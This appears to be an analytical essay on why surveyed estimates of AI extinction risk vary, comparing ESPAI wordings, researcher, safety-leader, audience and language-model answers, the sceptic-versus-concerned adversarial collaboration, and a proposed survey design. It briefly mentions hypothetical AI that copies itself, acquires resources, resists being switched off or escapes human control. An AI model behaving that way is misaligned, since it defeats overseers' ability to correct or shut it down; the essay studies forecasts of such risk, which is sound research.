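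Some of the spread among answers to the same wording is noise rather than disagreement, because the same person might write 5% one day and 10% the next. ESPAI doesn't measure this noise, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* measures it for AI systems by repeating every query five times. Nearly half the variance in single answers came from repeated runs of the same model at the same setting. People's answers may vary more or less than that.

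### The same question, different groups

The opposite comparison keeps the question roughly the same and changes who answers it. It starts with ESPAI's general question about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment.

| Group | Date | Answers | Median | Mean | Change from ESPAI's general question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | None |
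| Language models | November 2026 | 241 | 10% | 10.2% | Same words, plus requests for a 90% interval, a cause and an explanation |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34% | Deadline of 2100, and no mention of AI as the cause |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | March 2026 | 89 | 40–60% | 50.5% | "Unimpeded" development, and ranges instead of a free number |

The differences between these groups are much larger than those between ESPAI's wordings. If equal numbers of researchers and Harvard attendees answered, and both groups had a standard deviation of 23, the difference between the groups would account for over a third of the variance. It would account for about 13% if the groups were researchers and safety leaders.

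Self-selection probably explains much of this. The Harvard audience had come to hear Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the safety leaders had made careers out of reducing such risks. Familiarity with the subject doesn't seem to explain the audience's high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that, before the talk, people who had read a great deal about the arguments gave similar estimates to people who had read little. The passage of time is harder to rule out, although the mean among AI researchers rose by only about two points between the 2023 and 2024 rounds of ESPAI.

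The added clause could matter too. Attendees had to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which excludes a future in which governments step in. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that assumptions about countermeasures can change answers considerably. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, including inequality and environmental harm. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming practical countermeasures, they gave only five risks odds that high. These catastrophes are far smaller than extinction, so the result can't be used to correct the Harvard figure, but it suggests that the "unimpeded" clause could have affected answers.

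After about an hour of talk and discussion, the same people answered the same question again, and their mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. That 6.4-point rise is larger than the five-point gap between the highest and lowest of ESPAI's three extinction questions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the rise may be due to social pressure. But the talk was about artificial superintelligence, so some attendees may also have pictured a more powerful machine the second time they read "future AI advances".

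The language models are the one group that received ESPAI's question word for word. Their answers were much more uniform than people's, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8% and the middle 90% of researchers between 0% and 70%. The models could agree even if the question is unclear, because they have learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of this kind, and may repeat a familiar number. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of their explanations. The models' agreement therefore doesn't show that the question is clear and that the researchers simply disagree.

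Groups also give different risk estimates when they are given the same definition of a capability level. A survey reviewed by Epoch AI asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and also asked them about the consequences of HLMI, using ESPAI's definition. Three-quarters put the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes above 10%, whereas only 38% of ESPAI's respondents had put it at 10% or more in 2023. Most of the forecasters had come through the organisers' newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The definition still leaves room for interpretation, since Epoch AI's reviewer wrote that it "seemingly" included robotics.

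Forecasters can also disagree widely about a single question. All XPT forecasters answered the same extinction question, and in the tournament's data for 2100, after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile is one in a million or lower and the 95th is 37%. The definition of extinction and the deadline were the same for everyone, so they can't explain this spread, but the question did not specify what the AI could do.

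### Eight weeks with shared definitions

People who answer a survey in a few minutes may disagree because they haven't thought about the definitions or heard the other side. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to remove both causes. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 people concerned about it in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended several of them.

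The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone used the same definition of existential catastrophe: human extinction, or a collapse before 2100 that keeps either the population under one million or annual global GDP under $1 trillion for at least a million years.

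| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| "Powerful AI" by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Global growth above 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
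| At least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap in catastrophe estimates shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of the six attributed the change to the political response to AI that spring, not to the sceptics' arguments. At the end, the highest forecast among sceptics was 2% and the lowest among concerned participants was 2.4%, so the two groups still didn't overlap.

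The spread in risk estimates doesn't seem to come from participants misunderstanding each other's arguments. In a final survey, they listed the other side's best arguments, and their lists largely matched what the other side had written.

The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow their disagreement. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what risk they would assign if it happened. The disagreement should narrow most from learning whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group had concluded that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For a typical pair of opponents, this should shrink the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5, mostly because the concerned person would worry less if the evaluators found no such abilities.

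Different expectations about whether "powerful AI" will arrive can't explain the gap. The project defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and both groups thought it would very probably exist by 2100. If neither group sees any risk without it, and we treat each group's medians as one person's beliefs, the risk given powerful AI is 0.12 / 0.90 = 0.13% for the sceptics and 20 / 0.88 = 23% for the concerned group. The concerned estimate is still about 170 times the sceptical one, so asking everyone to assume powerful AI would have left the disagreement about the same size.

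The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered more harms and a longer period. The harms were extinction caused by AI, a drop of at least half in the human population, and average self-rated well-being below 4 out of 10.

| At least one of these harms | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
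| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The rows don't add up because they are medians.)

Widening the set of harms and extending the deadline both reduce the ratio between the two groups' estimates. The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe before 2100 is 167 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of harms before 2100, it is less than five times the sceptics', and extending the deadline to 3023 reduces the ratio to 1.3. In percentage points, however, the wider set of harms increases the gap before 2100 from 20 to 27, and only the longer deadline narrows it. Even with that deadline, the groups agree less than the medians suggest, because at least three-quarters of the concerned group gave these harms a higher probability than the median sceptic did.

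Changing the outcome and the deadline in a question can turn a huge disagreement into a modest one. This happens because the questions cover different parts of the sceptics' view, not because of a framing effect. The sceptics think that killing nearly everyone is very hard and that most dangers will arrive after this century.

### What people imagine when the words are the same

When people interpret the same wording differently, all of these comparisons count that as a difference between people, which adds to the variance within a wording. The 99.4% is therefore an upper limit on the share of variance that comes from disagreement about the risk itself, and the true share may be much smaller.

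The adversarial collaboration shows signs of this problem even though its participants spent weeks on the definitions. Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, but every sceptic's forecast for economic growth above 15% by 2070 was lower than every concerned participant's. The groups' median dates for AI displacing humans were 405 years apart. The sceptics explained that a "long tail" of important tasks might still need people, that physical skills could lag behind mental ones, and that AI might remain a tool. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Some of this disagreement is about what society would do with a given machine. But the groups may also have pictured different machines, because the definition fits both one that still needs people for important tasks and one that can run an economy without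 them.

Participants disagreed about whether the same condition would raise or lower the risk. Of the 22 participants, ten thought that growth above 15% would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, while others thought it meant that dangerous AI was on its way.

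Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people's expectations about danger affected how they read the questions. When told to assume that an AI had resisted being shut down, a worried person may picture it defying governments, while a sceptic may picture a harmless incident that only technically counts. One sceptic wrote that the abilities in the METR question might exist in a weak, "Yes, but only barely" form. If this is common, differences in interpretation are hard to separate from disagreement about risk, even in principle, because people's views of the risk affect what kind of AI they imagine.

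Risk estimates can also differ when everyone reads the question correctly. If a question doesn't specify how capable AI will be, someone who expects little from AI should give a low estimate. Peter McCluskey, whom Astral Codex Ten describes as one of the XPT superforecasters more concerned about AI, wrote that after months of discussion his team still disagreed about whether AI would have a big impact this century. He guessed that around half of that disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI will be. Many superforecasters, he wrote, suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had come before earlier disappointments. He wanted to focus on when AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would pass human level, but the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions.

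His figure is one participant's impression, and he had taken a side in the argument. But informed people do hold very different expectations about AI, even when the milestone is fairly precise. Sarma and colleagues point out that on LEAP's 2025 question about AI and the Millennium Prize problems, a quarter of the experts gave about 30% or less and another quarter gave about 81% or more.

The adversarial collaboration allows a rough check of McCluskey's guess. Suppose that a catastrophe requires AI to have displaced humans as the main force in the world, and that each group thinks the yearly chance of displacement is constant. The sceptics' median date of 2450 then implies a 12% chance by 2100, and the concerned group's median date of 2045 implies 91%. Dividing each group's catastrophe estimate by its chance of displacement gives a conditional risk of about 1% for the sceptics and 22% for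 the concerned group. The ratio between the groups falls from 167 to about 22, which removes 40% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. That is close to McCluskey's guess of half, but it probably overstates the role of capability, because someone who expects people to keep very capable AI under control will also give a late date for displacement.

Other evidence on this question varies widely. In the XPT's follow-up survey, the logarithmic gap between superforecasters and AI experts was 18% smaller when forecasts assumed AGI and half as large when they assumed TAI, though only 23 experts took part. Among the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026, those who expected AGI sooner gave somewhat higher risk estimates, but the correlation was −0.25, so the expected date accounts for only about 6% of the variance. Nearly all of them expected AGI within 20 years, which limits how much the date could matter.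 Superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument thought his APS systems were more likely than he did, so their lower risk estimate can't be the result of expecting less capable AI.

The result depends heavily on which milestone the question uses. Asking people to assume "powerful AI" removes none of the gap in risk estimates between the sceptical and concerned groups, while asking them to assume AI that has displaced humans might remove 40%. Much of the groups' disagreement about capability seems to concern what happens between those two milestones, so a survey that specified a level both groups already expect would not capture it.

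### An experiment that would separate wording from interpretation

A survey could measure these effects separately by making two random assignments. One would determine whether a respondent reads about a system that can do most computer-based work, HLMI, or machines vastly better than people at everything. Every version would tell respondents to assume that the system exists by 2050, and would use the same outcome, deadline and answer format. Every version would also make the same assumption about regulation, so that nobody reads a higher capability level as a sign that safety efforts had failed.

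The other assignment would vary how much detail people get. At each capability level, half would read a one-line definition. The rest would read a page explaining whether the AI is one system or many, whether it makes its own long-range plans, what laboratories and networks it can access, and how far it surpasses people at its strongest skills.

After giving a probability, every respondent would answer the same checklist about the AI they had in mind: whether it could run a company for a year without help, design a new pathogen, or copy itself to other computers and resist being switched off. The checklist has to come after the probability, because mentioning pathogens first could change the number respondents give.

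If *R* is a person's risk estimate, *L* the capability level they read about and *I* the system they say they imagined, the variance splits into three parts:

$$\text{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(E[R \mid L])}_{\text{stated level}} + \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(E[R \mid L, I] \mid L)]}_{\text{imagined system}} + \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(R \mid L, I)]}_{\text{everything else}}$$

The ESPAI calculation combines the last two parts because nobody recorded *I*, the system each respondent pictured. If *I* were recorded, the middle part would show how much of the variation in estimates among people who read the same words is associated with what they pictured. It couldn't show that what they pictured caused their estimates, since people who already fear AI may picture a stronger system.

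The detailed version helps separate disagreement about what HLMI is from disagreement about how dangerous it would be. Suppose that Karin and Leo both read the one-line definition. Karin pictures a single system with plans of its own and answers 30%, while Leo pictures thousands of obedient programs and answers 3%. If the page-long definition would lead both to answer 15%, they mostly disagreed about what HLMI is, but if they would still answer 30% and 3%, they disagree about the danger. Each respondent reads only one version, so the comparison has to be between groups. If interpretation is an important cause of the spread, answers to the detailed question should lie closer together.

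A survey as large as ESPAI, with about 1,300 people reading each length of description, could probably detect a 10% fall in the SD, or about a 20% fall in the variance. But higher answers also tend to be more spread out, as they were on the loss-of-control question. If the extra detail made catastrophe more vivid and raised everyone's estimates, it could hide a real narrowing of the spread, so the analysis would have to allow for the change in the mean.

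No published study appears to have run this design, although several have used parts of it. ESPAI assigns wordings at random but has never changed only the capability level in a risk question. LEAP changed the scenario and kept the outcome and deadlines fixed, but published its medians without a measure of what panelists imagined. The language-model study made a simple check on interpretation by asking each model for the most likely cause of the catastrophe, and 88% of the answers named loss of control over AI. It used only one wording and left others to future work. In its summary of the adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute says it has yet to settle how much the results would change with better questions or definitions.
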